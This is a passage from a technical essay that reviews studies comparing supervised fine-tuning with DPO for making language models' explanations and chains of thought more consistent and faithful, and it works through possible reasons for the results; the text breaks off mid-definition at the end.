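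The SFT model trained on the highest-scoring explanation for each question. The DPO model trained on the same explanation paired with the lowest-scoring one. Both trained for ten epochs with the same batch size and optimiser. Each trained model then answered new questions and explained its own answers, with these results:

| | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five | Answer accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
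| Before training | 5.0 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 70.3% |
| After SFT | −3.5 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 71.5% |
| After DPO | 7.9 | 20.6 | 33.5 | 69.7% |

SFT cut the mean score by more than 40%. Admoni and colleagues conclude that raising the likelihood of consistent explanations is not enough without comparing them to rejected ones.

The size of the drop is strange, though. The SFT model was trained on the model's own explanations, selected for high consistency. If it had learned to write explanations like those, its mean would have risen towards 31. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some improvement, at least early in training, because SFT on a model's own successful samples pushes in the same direction as RL does on average, and picking the best of five explanations is a similar kind of selection. Failing to learn consistency would have left the score at about 18, so something else must have pushed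 it down to 11.

One possible cause of the drop is overtraining, since the model may have started to memorise the roughly 7,600 explanations over ten epochs. Another is that attribution depends on the model's parameters as well as the text, so training can change which prompt words matter for an explanation even if the explanation stays the same. The problem seems to lie mostly in the explanations rather than the answers, because the mean was still only 11.4 when the SFT model explained the untrained model's answers. SFT on randomly chosen explanations would have been a useful control. If that also lowered the score to about 11, the drop would be little evidence about consistency in particular.

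The drop also depends on how one compares the attribution scores. Admoni and colleagues report cosine similarity too, which reflects the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Mean similarity was 8.1 before training, 8.2 after SFT and 9.7 after DPO. They have good reason to prefer rank correlation, because it separates the best explanations from the worst much more clearly. Still, DPO scores highest on both measures, while SFT clearly damages a model's explanations of its own answers only on rank correlation.

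A similar result holds for truthfulness, which is a property of the output. In *GRATH* (2024), SFT on correct answers alone mostly made a model less truthful, while DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers mostly made it more truthful. The SFT model did worse when the test questions were further from the training data. So SFT on good examples can weaken the property they show, even when a reader could check that property from one answer. This makes it harder to attribute Admoni and colleagues' result to something special about explanations.

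### How much did DPO gain?

DPO raised the mean score from 18.2 to 20.6. Before training, the best of five explanations averaged 31.3, so DPO closed only about 18% of the gap. A developer could get much higher scores without training by sampling five explanations and keeping the best, although this means running the attribution method six times per question. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO because LIME's scores are noisy, so the best of five scores higher partly by luck.

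The gain was small but fairly dependable across the Llama models. Admoni and colleagues trained two of them on two datasets with two attribution methods, and the mean rose in all eight combinations, by 1.1 to 5.2 points. Models trained on ECQA or on easy school science questions also improved by 1.5 to 2.6 points on two other datasets. However, the SFT comparison covers only one of the eight combinations, so it is unknown whether SFT would have done as badly in the other seven.

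Some of the published percentages make the gains look larger than they are. Admoni and colleagues report that DPO increased the larger model's worst-of-five score on the easy science questions by 92.6%, from −1.9 to 1.8. A percentage increase doesn't mean much when the starting value is negative, and the ranking of words for the explanation was almost unrelated to the ranking for the answer both before and after DPO.

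The result for a different model family is weaker still. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO moved the worst-of-five score from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. Admoni and colleagues say the trends from the Llama models hold. But their margins of error for Llama are around 0.3 points, so the two gains of 0.04 are indistinguishable from no change, and the only sizeable change was the drop in the median.

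The gains also did not carry over between attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues trained some models using Layer Integrated Gradients, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and then evaluated them with LIME. The mean on ECQA went from 17.68 to 17.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.36 to 19.23 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Admoni and colleagues think this is because the two methods measure different things. They reject the alternative, that the models learned to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though the models were never trained on it. That argument isn't very strong, since cosine similarity and the measure used in training rely on the same attribution scores, and a quirk in those scores could raise both.

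People could not tell the difference either. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.92 for the untrained models and 2.88 for the DPO models. This suggests that DPO did not harm the quality of the text, and it is what we would expect if readers can't see consistency in a single explanation. But it leaves open whether a two-point improvement in consistency helps a reader.

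### A second comparison, on six measures

Sun and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on chains of thought, with more models and more measures. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question from Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from OpenBookQA (elementary science with a relevant fact supplied) and LogiQA (logic problems). They scored every chain on one measure of faithfulness, then trained an SFT model on the best chain for each question and a DPO model on the best and the worst. They did this for five measures, three models and two datasets, giving 30 runs per method, and evaluated each trained model on six measures.

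Four of the measures alter the chain of thought and record the effect on the probability of the model's original answer:

- *Early answering* cuts off a third of the reasoning.
- *Filler token* replaces the reasoning with dots.
- *Adding mistake* has another model swap a word for its opposite.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the start of the reasoning.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three should make that answer much less likely. Paraphrasing should not affect how likely the answer is, so a smaller change is better in that case.

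The fifth measure, CC-SHAP, comes from Parcalabescu and Frank and compares attributions for the answer and the reasoning, much as Admoni and colleagues do. It was too slow for training, so it served only for evaluation. The sixth, which Sun and colleagues call parametric faithfulness, changes the model rather than the text. It trains the model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time and measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. This takes about 20 minutes per question.

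Overall, SFT improved faithfulness by an average of 0.013 and DPO by 0.020. For the measures that alter the reasoning, a gain of 0.02 roughly means that the answer's probability shifts two percentage points further in the right direction. SFT improved the measure it trained towards in 26 of 30 runs, and DPO in 29 of 30, so imitation usually worked here, unlike on ECQA. SFT also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by an average of 7.83 percentage points, compared with 6.30 for DPO. Neither method changed accuracy much on LogiQA.

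Sun and colleagues nevertheless draw the same conclusion as Admoni and colleagues, that maximising the likelihood of faithful reasoning is not enough. Their own detailed results support this less well than the overall averages do. Averaging the 30 runs for each method separately on each measure gives:

| Average gain | SFT | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early answering | +0.016 | +0.024 |
| Filler token | +0.021 | +0.020 |
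| Adding mistake | −0.012 | +0.041 |
| Paraphrasing | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Parametric | +0.037 | +0.014 |

(The SFT column averages 0.014, slightly more than the published 0.013.)

DPO's whole lead comes from one measure, adding mistake. Over the other five, SFT's average gain is about 0.019 and DPO's is about 0.015. SFT gained more than twice as much as DPO on the parametric measure, the only one that tests what happens inside the model. DPO's advantage appears on LogiQA, while the two methods are almost level on OpenBookQA, at 0.016 for SFT and 0.017 for DPO.

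These averages mostly come from models trained towards a different measure, so it may be fairer to compare only how much each method improved the measure it targeted. On that basis DPO's lead is larger, with a gain of 0.043 against 0.018 for SFT. But nearly all of that lead again comes from the runs that targeted adding mistake. Without them, the gains are 0.027 for DPO and 0.025 for SFT. Those runs also include three of the four cases where SFT failed to improve its target.

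Sun and colleagues examined the chains of thought from Qwen2.5-7B whose scores rose most after DPO. Eight of them improved markedly on adding mistake alone. All eight had originally contained redundant elaboration, and DPO mostly condensed them, from 899 characters to 730 on average. This could explain their higher scores, because reversing a word is more likely to change the answer when the reasoning makes each point only once. But a reader can spot redundancy in a single chain of thought, so part of DPO's advantage may come from an ordinary property of the output. Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the average length of all chains of thought changed little, and eight examples from one model on OpenBookQA don't establish what happened on LogiQA.

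The measures also conflict. In 8 of 12 cases, training towards the adding mistake measure made the paraphrasing score worse. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because adding mistake rewards reasoning that is sensitive to changes, while paraphrasing rewards reasoning that is robust to them. As with the two attribution methods, a model that improves on one measure may not improve on another, so which training method does better depends partly on which measures a researcher includes.

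It is also unclear whether the overall difference of 0.007 is more than noise. Sun and colleagues give confidence intervals for some of the trained models compared with their starting points, but none for DPO compared with SFT. Some of the intervals are wide. For example, when Gemma was trained with DPO towards adding mistake on LogiQA, its gain of 0.142 had a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.307.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the paper verbatim as a chapter, so its matching results are not an independent replication.

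### Baselines that never saw an explanation

Zhao and Daumé report much larger improvements from DPO. Their measure, called PEX (for prediction-explanation consistency), builds on the *weight of evidence*, an older statistical idea about how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds of a hypothesis. For a question $q$, a verdict $a$, the opposite verdict $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$, they start from

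$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(e \mid q, a)}{M(e \mid q, \neg a)},$$

where $M$ is the model's probability. This is high if the model would be much more likely to write the explanation for its own verdict than for the opposite one.

The probability of a whole explanation is hard to estimate reliably and depends on its length. Zhao and Daumé therefore use Bayes' rule to rewrite the score in terms of the verdict's probability:

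$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log \frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}.$$

The first term is the log-odds of the verdict with the explanation, and the second is the log-odds without it. Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If an explanation raises this to 95%, the odds become 19 to 1 and the score is log 19 − log 4, or about 1.6. If the explanation lowers the probability to 60%, the score is about −1.0, even though "truthful" is still the more likely verdict. The two formulas are equal in theory, but a language model's answers to the two kinds of prompt need not be consistent with Bayes' rule, so Zhao and Daumé call the version they use "adjusted" PEX.

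They count a negative score as inconsistent and, following earlier work, a score above 2 as consistent. Before DPO, 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5-9B, 75% from Llama-2-13B and 86% from Mistral-7B were inconsistent. The scores depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. Across three versions of the prompt, the rankings of explanations agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

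All of these models had already been through SFT. Before it, Llama-2 and Mistral were barely better than guessing at whether a review was fake, so Zhao and Daumé first trained each model to give the right verdict. The training loss was

$$L = -\sum_{(q,a)} \log M(a \mid q),$$

which contains no explanation at all. The models saw 960 hotel reviews or 1,200 Amazon product reviews with their labels, for 20 epochs, and learned to detect fake reviews with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 100) of 93 or 94. These are the models that Zhao and Daumé call SFT when they report that DPO significantly improves on it.

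This kind of training might also explain some of the negative scores. The models had learned to go straight from a review to a verdict, perhaps often with great confidence. Any text placed between the two could have lowered that confidence, regardless of its content.

For DPO, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each training review and ranked them by PEX. They drew the chosen explanations from the top 10% and the rejected ones from the bottom 10% (5% for the Amazon reviews). Average PEX rose by 2.8 to 5.1 points for Mistral, 2.6 to 6.6 for Llama-2 and 1.8 to 3.8 for Yi-1.5. With natural logarithms, a rise of 2 points multiplies the odds by about seven, so these gains are large. Zhao and Daumé also report the gains as percentages, from 43.1% to 292.3%, but points are easier to interpret because some of the averages are negative.

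Mistral's average on the hotel reviews stayed below zero even after DPO. Zhao and Daumé trace this to the explanations sampled from Mistral. Even the best explanation for each review averaged −2.1 on the hotel reviews and −2.8 on the Amazon reviews. The researchers kept Amazon pairs in which both explanations scored below zero, so many of Mistral's chosen explanations must have counted against the verdict they were supposed to support.

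Preference pairs could have an advantage here because DPO only needs one explanation to be better than another, while SFT needs examples worth copying. But we can't tell without an SFT model trained on the same chosen explanations. Those explanations were still better than Mistral's average, so copying them might have helped too.

Zhao and Daumé then tested whether the more consistent explanations were also more faithful. They trained a "student" model to imitate the verdicts of the label-trained model, the "teacher", using 10 or 20 examples. Some students saw only the teacher's verdicts, some also saw explanations from the label-trained model, and some saw explanations from the DPO model instead. Nobody gave the students explanations at test time. A student should predict the teacher better if the explanations it learned from contain accurate information about how the teacher decides. The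 average F1 scores were:

| | Verdicts only | With label-trained model's explanations | With DPO model's explanations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral, hotels | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, Amazon | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, Amazon | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The DPO explanations helped most in every row, by 1.5 to 9.7 points over the label-trained model's explanations. The largest gain, also the noisiest, was on the Amazon reviews with ten examples, where the Yi-1.5 students scored 68.0 ± 11.8 with the label-trained model's explanations and 81.9 ± 8.1 with DPO's.

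What the students learned is less clear. The teachers were right about 93% or 94% of the time on validation data, so a student that gets better at spotting fake reviews will also agree with its teacher more often. The DPO explanations may have been better at helping students spot fake reviews without being more accurate accounts of how the teacher decided.

The baseline is the bigger problem for the question of whether imitation works. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a weighted form of SFT on high-scoring reasoning, without any rejected examples. Their reasoning became much more faithful, on the measure they were trained for, than that of models trained only on final answers. So SFT can also beat a baseline that never trained on explanations, as DPO does. Training on well-chosen explanations with either method may be better than not training on explanations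 at all.

Other direct comparisons provide little evidence on this question. In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), researchers read 100 chains of thought and judged 74% of them relevant after SFT and 77% after DPO on one task, and 54% and 59% on another. With samples this small, differences of three to five points could easily be chance, and a reader can judge relevance from the text. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) has a well-matched imitation arm, SFT on filtered samples, which GRPO beat by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, but it measures correct answers to counting problems. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares two methods that both learn from worse samples, so neither is plain imitation.

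### What else differs between SFT and DPO?

That leaves the comparisons by Admoni and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues as the best evidence. In both, the SFT and DPO models trained on the same good explanations. But switching from SFT to DPO does more than add the bad explanations.

The simplest difference is that DPO trains on two explanations per question and SFT on one, so with equal numbers of epochs the DPO model processes about twice as much text. The second explanation might help just by showing the model a wider range of explanations. Training the SFT model on the two best explanations for each question would control for this, but it would also lower the average quality of what the model copies.

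DPO also has a reference model, and a larger $\beta$ makes its gradient shrink sooner as the model learns to separate a pair. Zhao and Daumé and Sun and colleagues both set $\beta$ to 0.1, at which the gradient shrinks very slowly. For the ECQA comparison, Admoni and colleagues used 5.13. With the standard DPO loss, the gradient's multiplier then falls to a fifth of its starting value once

$$m = \frac{\log 9}{5.13} \approx 0.43,$$

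which means that the ratio of the chosen explanation's probability to the rejected one's has grown by only about 54%. For two explanations of 100 tokens, that is a change of less than half a percent per token.

So the DPO model on ECQA probably stopped learning from each pair soon after it began to prefer the right explanation, and it may have stayed very close to the original model. The SFT loss kept training the model to make the same explanations more likely through all ten epochs. This difference could account for much of the pattern in the results, where DPO produced a small improvement and SFT a large drop. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, where $\beta$ was 0.1 and DPO could change the model much more, SFT and DPO gave similar results. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

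SFT can use a reference model, as DPO does. Swaroop and colleagues added one to SFT by penalising the KL divergence from the original model. If Admoni and colleagues had trained their SFT model with a similar penalty, its score might not have fallen. In that case, part of the benefit they attribute to rejected explanations would come from the reference model.

The researchers may also have tuned DPO more carefully than SFT, since both groups built their methods around preference pairs and used SFT as a baseline. The DPO settings differ for each model and dataset, and values such as a $\beta$ of 5.13 and a learning rate of 4.21 × 10⁻⁶ look like the output of an automated search. Admoni and colleagues used a learning rate about 65% higher for SFT, 6.95 × 10⁻⁶, and don't describe how they chose it. Sun and colleagues tabulate the training settings for DPO only.

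A cleaner experiment would tune both methods equally hard, give both the same penalty for moving away from the original model, and compare the trained models at the same distance from it. It would also repeat each run several times and use more than one measure of consistency. These changes would take little time compared with scoring the explanations, which takes 20 minutes per explanation with Sun and colleagues' slowest measure.

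## Why might raising the probability of consistent explanations fail to make a model consistent?

A model trained to copy the best of five of its own explanations should, with enough data, write explanations roughly as consistent as the best of five. In the experiment by Admoni and colleagues, this would have raised the mean score from about 18 to about 31, but SFT lowered it to about 11.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show why the score should rise. Let $Q(e)$ be the share of a model's explanations for question $x$ that score lower than explanation $e$. If someone samples $n$ explanations and keeps the best, the result follows the distribution

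$$\pi^{(n)}(e \mid x) = n\,Q(e)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(e \mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. With $n = 5$, the very best explanations become five times as likely, and a median one becomes about 0.3 times as likely. Given unlimited data, SFT on the winning explanations reaches its lowest loss when the model has exactly this distribution.

Raising the probability of consistent explanations to make a model consistent assumes that the model can represent their distribution. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares SFT on good outputs with training a separate model to pick the best of several samples. In their theory, SFT does better if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, which method does better depends on how the assumption fails.

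Copying successes once can help even when it doesn't produce the best possible behaviour. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win 37.5% of games, while a model that copies only their winning games wins about 67%. The model still starts with a heart too often, because most random players who started with a diamond picked a heart later and lost.

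Real training can be much slower than the theory suggests. Gui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and found that SFT on the best ones improved the model only marginally. Training with a contrastive loss on the best and worst of the same samples improved it much more. The tasks were dialogue and summarization, scored by a reward model, so this is again an advantage of contrast for a property of the output.

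Neither slow learning nor noise can explain a fall in the score, though. If the highest-scoring explanations on ECQA had gotten their scores purely by luck, training on them would have been like training on random ones, and the mean should have stayed near 18.

DPO also fell well short of 31, and the theory suggests why. By Gui and colleagues' formula, the best-of-five distribution widens the gap in log-probability between the best and worst explanations by an average of

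$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k} \approx 8.3.$$

On ECQA, the large $\beta$ would have slowed DPO sharply once the gap had widened by about 0.43, a twentieth of the change needed.

Overfitting is the simplest explanation for the drop in consistency after SFT. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT removes noise during a brief early stage and then mostly overfits. If that happened here, the consistency score might have risen in the first one or two of the ten epochs and then fallen. Scoring the model after each epoch would show whether it did.

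There are at least four more specific explanations. Most of the mathematics behind them is solid, but their role in the ECQA result is conjecture.

### The explanation becomes more likely under both verdicts

Zhao and Daumé's original score compares an explanation's probability given the model's verdict, $M(e \mid a)$, with its probability given the opposite verdict, $M(e \mid \neg a)$. Suppose SFT raises $M(e \mid a)$ from 0.020 to 0.040 and $M(e \mid \neg a)$ from 0.018 to 0.036. The explanation is now twice as likely, and the SFT loss has fallen. But the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1.11, so the explanation is no more consistent than before.

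SFT trains only on the explanation that follows the model's own verdict. The other probability can rise too because the same parameters produce both. To see how, let $g_a$ be the gradient of $\log M(e \mid a)$ and $g_{\neg a}$ the gradient of $\log M(e \mid \neg a)$. A small SFT step of size $\eta$ along $g_a$ changes the two log-probabilities by about

$$\eta\,\lVert g_a \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,\langle g_a, g_{\neg a} \rangle,$$

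so the consistency score changes by about

$$\Delta C \approx \eta\big(\lVert g_a \rVert^2 - \langle g_a, g_{\neg a} \rangle\big).$$

If the gradients are identical, the score does not change. They may well be similar here, because Zhao and Daumé's two prompts contain the same review and differ only in whether it is described as truthful or deceptive.

Training can even lower the score. Suppose a word has probability 0.8 after the model's verdict and 0.4 after the opposite one, a ratio of 2. If training raises the word's logit by 1 in both cases, the probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.64, and the ratio drops to 1.4. The word was already likely after the model's verdict, so its probability had less room to rise.

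This kind of spillover does happen. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT kept raising the probability of answering one training question with the response to another, which they suggest is a cause of hallucination. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their general formula for the effect. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), human evaluators traced about 87% of hallucinated phrases in SFT models' responses to the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, that learning one fact shifts the answer to another prompt in proportion to how much the two overlap. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT raised the average log-probability of most outputs whether or not their quality had improved. However, none of these results concerns the same explanation under two opposite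 verdicts.

Spillover may not prevent SFT from making the model consistent in the long run. The training data contains reviews with each verdict, and as the model learns good explanations for "deceptive", explanations that suit only "truthful" become less likely there. With enough data, this should correct the ratio.

This account does not clearly favour DPO either. A DPO pair compares two explanations given the same verdict, but the consistency score compares how probable a single explanation is after the model's verdict and after the opposite one. Training could therefore raise the probability of the chosen explanation relative to the rejected one under both verdicts without changing the chosen explanation's consistency score. A loss aimed directly at the score would raise an explanation's probability after the model's verdict and lower the same explanation's probability after the opposite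 verdict.

The drop on ECQA was in a different measure, but a similar problem could affect it. If SFT makes an explanation more likely whether or not LIME hides parts of the question, the differences that LIME measures may shrink, and noise may then affect the ranking more. A few large attribution scores could still stand out from the noise even if the order of the many small ones became nearly random. That could explain why SFT lowered rank correlation but barely changed cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the large scores. This account would be hard to defend if the attribution scores were as large after SFT as before.

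### SFT also trains on the shared style

A good explanation and a bad one usually have much in common. Both might start with "The best answer is", name the chosen option and end with a similar phrase. SFT trains on every token in the good explanation, although only a few of them make it more consistent than the bad one.

Stylistic tokens waste less of the training than their number suggests, because SFT's update on a token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$, as *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also notes. Suppose an explanation has 90 stylistic tokens with probability 0.95 and 10 important ones with probability 0.3. The values of $1-p$ add up to 4.5 for the stylistic tokens and 7 for the important ones, so the stylistic tokens make up 90% of the text but only 39% of the combined sum.

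A preference pair can remove some of the rest. Suppose both explanations start with the same words $s$, differ in one word, $d^+$ or $d^-$, and end with the same words $t$. The difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\big[\log\pi(d^+ \mid x,s) - \log\pi(d^- \mid x,s)\big] + \big[\log\pi(t \mid x,s,d^+) - \log\pi(t \mid x,s,d^-)\big].$$

The opening cancels exactly, but the ending cancels only in part because it follows different text in each version. How much cancels depends on how similarly the model processes the two versions. If one explanation has an extra word near the start, exact cancellation ends there, even if the remaining words are identical.

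But SFT on a model's own samples already contains a comparison of this kind. For any model, the average gradient over its own samples is zero:

$$\sum_e \pi_\theta(e \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_e \pi_\theta(e \mid x) = 0.$$

At the start of training, the gradient averages to zero over all the explanations, so SFT on the best ones in effect compares them with the average. A habit that is equally common in good and ordinary explanations therefore cancels out across the data set, even without rejected examples. The best of five explanations scores at the 83rd percentile on average and the worst at the 17th, so the gap between them, which DPO uses, is twice as wide as the gap between the best and the average, which SFT uses. The two methods' gradients may still point in much the same direction.

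The cancellation in SFT fails if the samples don't come from the model's ordinary distribution, and on ECQA they didn't. Admoni and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, and excluded the least likely ones. If a habit has probability 0.80 and there is only one alternative, the habit appears in about 88% of samples at that temperature. If SFT reproduces those samples perfectly, the model's probability for the habit rises to 0.88, and sampling again at 0.7 produces it about 94% of the time. The cutoff would strengthen it further. DPO mostly avoids this at the start of training, because the chosen and rejected explanations both contain the exaggerated habit.

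The two methods do differ in this way, but it is only a guess that stronger habits would lower consistency, perhaps because stock phrases depend less on the words that determined the answer. If SFT had made the explanations more alike, the gap between the best and worst of five should have narrowed, but it grew from 26.3 to 27.9 points. This is slight evidence against the guess, since noise in LIME can create a large gap even between very similar texts.

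A direct test would be to rerun SFT with the loss applied only to tokens where the best and worst explanations differ. If the score still fell to around 11, shared style would not be the cause.

### The score depends on the model being trained

A consistency score depends on the model's parameters as well as the text, so training changes both which explanations the model writes and the scores those explanations would get.

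For one question $x$, let $C_\theta(x,e)$ be the score of explanation $e$ under parameters $\theta$. The average score is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C_\theta(x,e)\big] = \sum_e \pi_\theta(e \mid x)\,C_\theta(x,e).$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, they are

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C_\theta(x,e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x)\big]}_{\text{write higher-scoring explanations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(x,e)\big]}_{\text{change what explanations score}}.$$

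SFT on the best samples uses the score only to choose its training text. DPO uses it only to label one explanation as chosen and the other as rejected. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, multiply the gradient by the score but treat the score as a fixed number. All three leave out the second term, the gradient of the score itself. Recomputing the score during RL would keep it up to date but would not add this gradient.

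Making the more consistent explanation more likely can still leave a model less consistent on average, because training can also change how each explanation scores. Suppose a model writes two explanations equally often, one scoring 30 for consistency and the other 10, for an average of 20. If training makes the better one 80% likely and the scores stay the same, the average rises to 26. But if the same training lowers both scores by 12 points, the average falls to 14.

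For Zhao and Daumé's original score, the missing term would be fairly easy to compute:

$$\nabla_\theta C_\theta = \nabla_\theta \log M_\theta(e \mid a) - \nabla_\theta \log M_\theta(e \mid \neg a).$$

Rank correlation is harder to optimize with gradient descent because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient of the score is zero almost everywhere. The score jumps only when two words swap places. A developer would need a smooth substitute, such as cosine similarity.

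The Admoni results suggest that the score does move. The study evaluated each DPO model's explanations twice, once with the original model's answers and once with the trained model's. For Llama-3.2-3B, DPO raised the mean score across two datasets and two attribution methods by 0.6 points with the original model's answers and by 3.2 points with the trained model's. Although the training data contained only explanations, most of the improvement seems to have come from a change in which words the answers depended on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were closer, at 1.6 and 2.0 points.

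This improvement can come from the model changing how it makes decisions to match its explanations, rather than learning to report how it already makes them. That may be fine if the new way of deciding is just as good, but it's not ideal for anyone who wants explanations to describe the model's existing decisions.

SFT's drop doesn't follow this pattern, since it was almost as large when the original model supplied the answers. SFT may still have changed the explanations' attribution scores rather than their wording. One could test this by saving explanations written before training and scoring them again with the SFT model's parameters. If they still scored about 18, the drop would be due to the new wording rather than a change in how the model scores the same text.

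Zhao and Daumé avoided the problem by using their label-trained model, with its parameters frozen, to score explanations both before and after DPO. Their gains must therefore come from the text of the explanations. However, the results only measure how well the DPO model explains another model's verdicts, not how well it would explain its own.

### The model may copy the wrong feature

In imitation learning, a model can copy something that merely accompanies good behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a model can predict the driver's actions well by braking when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light only comes on after something else has caused the car to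 brake.

They tested the idea by adding the previous action to a model's input in several simple control tasks. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the model without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving experiments in Grand Theft Auto V, where a model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but travelled about half as far and collided nearly twice as often.

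Something similar could happen with explanations. Suppose the highest-scoring explanations on ECQA tended to repeat nouns from the question. They might have scored well because those nouns had influenced the answer, but SFT could teach the model to repeat nouns whether or not they mattered, and it would emphasise the wrong words on new questions. This is a conjecture, and the comparison with driving is imperfect. The driving models failed partly because their own actions took them into situations unlike the recordings, whereas the ECQA test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

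The loss on held-out explanations would help separate this account from overfitting. A model that has learned a misleading habit should predict new high-scoring explanations well, as the Pong model did with new demonstrations, while an overfitted model should predict them badly. If the SFT model's loss on held-out explanations had risen by the tenth epoch, overfitting would be the better account.

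A related problem arises when the data omits the reasons behind a demonstration. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told.

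If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that box 1 holds the prize. But suppose the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random and then treats its choice as if an expert had made it. Let $\Theta$ be the box that really holds the prize. The model's belief becomes

$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid A = 1) = 1,$$

although a random choice reveals nothing about the prize. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\text{do}(A = 1)$, which gives

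$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid \text{do}(A = 1)) = P(\Theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Douglas and colleagues apply this to language models. A model that can't confidently predict who wrote a research paper might output "Maxwell", then treat that output as evidence that Maxwell is the author and continue accordingly. Using a larger model or more of the same data doesn't remove the problem, because the model is predicting its training data correctly.

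This may help explain the hotel review for which GPT-4 gave the same reason for opposite verdicts. People who call a review deceptive have usually noticed something suspicious in it, and a model trained on human text could learn this connection. After calling a review "deceptive", the model may give the reasons such a person would probably have had, whatever led it to the verdict. If so, SFT on more explanations written by people would strengthen the habit, however good each explanation was.

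The account fits ECQA less well. Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model can see the hidden information, because conditioning on its own choice and intervening on it then give the same prediction. A language model that explains its answer can draw on its internal processing of the question, which may contain at least part of the reason for the answer. The explanations in the ECQA training data also came from the same model that learned from them, so there was no human expert with private reasons. The account is more persuasive when a model copies people or another model.

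Preference pairs wouldn't necessarily prevent a model from learning the wrong feature, because a pair controls only for what its two explanations have in common. If chosen explanations repeat more nouns than rejected ones, DPO will reinforce the repetition too. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot-learning tasks in which models were trained to infer what people wanted from pairwise preferences. Even with large numbers of pairs, the models learned features that accompanied the real goal instead of the goal itself. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to intervene, for example by switching the brake light on and asking the expert whether to brake. For an explanation, the equivalent is to change a word that it cites and check whether the model's answer changes.

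## What can be learned in principle without negative examples?

A better training method might avoid overfitting and spillover, but no method can learn some kinds of rules from good examples alone. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967. His paper became well known among psychologists because many of them think children rarely find out which sentences are ungrammatical.

In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one, and it sees the strings of the true language one at a time. They can come in any order, but each must appear eventually. After every string the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, after finitely many guesses, it settles on the true language for good.

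A small family of languages, adapted from a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, shows the difficulty. The strings are integers. For each $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ there is a candidate

$$L_n = \{-n, -n+1, -n+2, \dots\},$$

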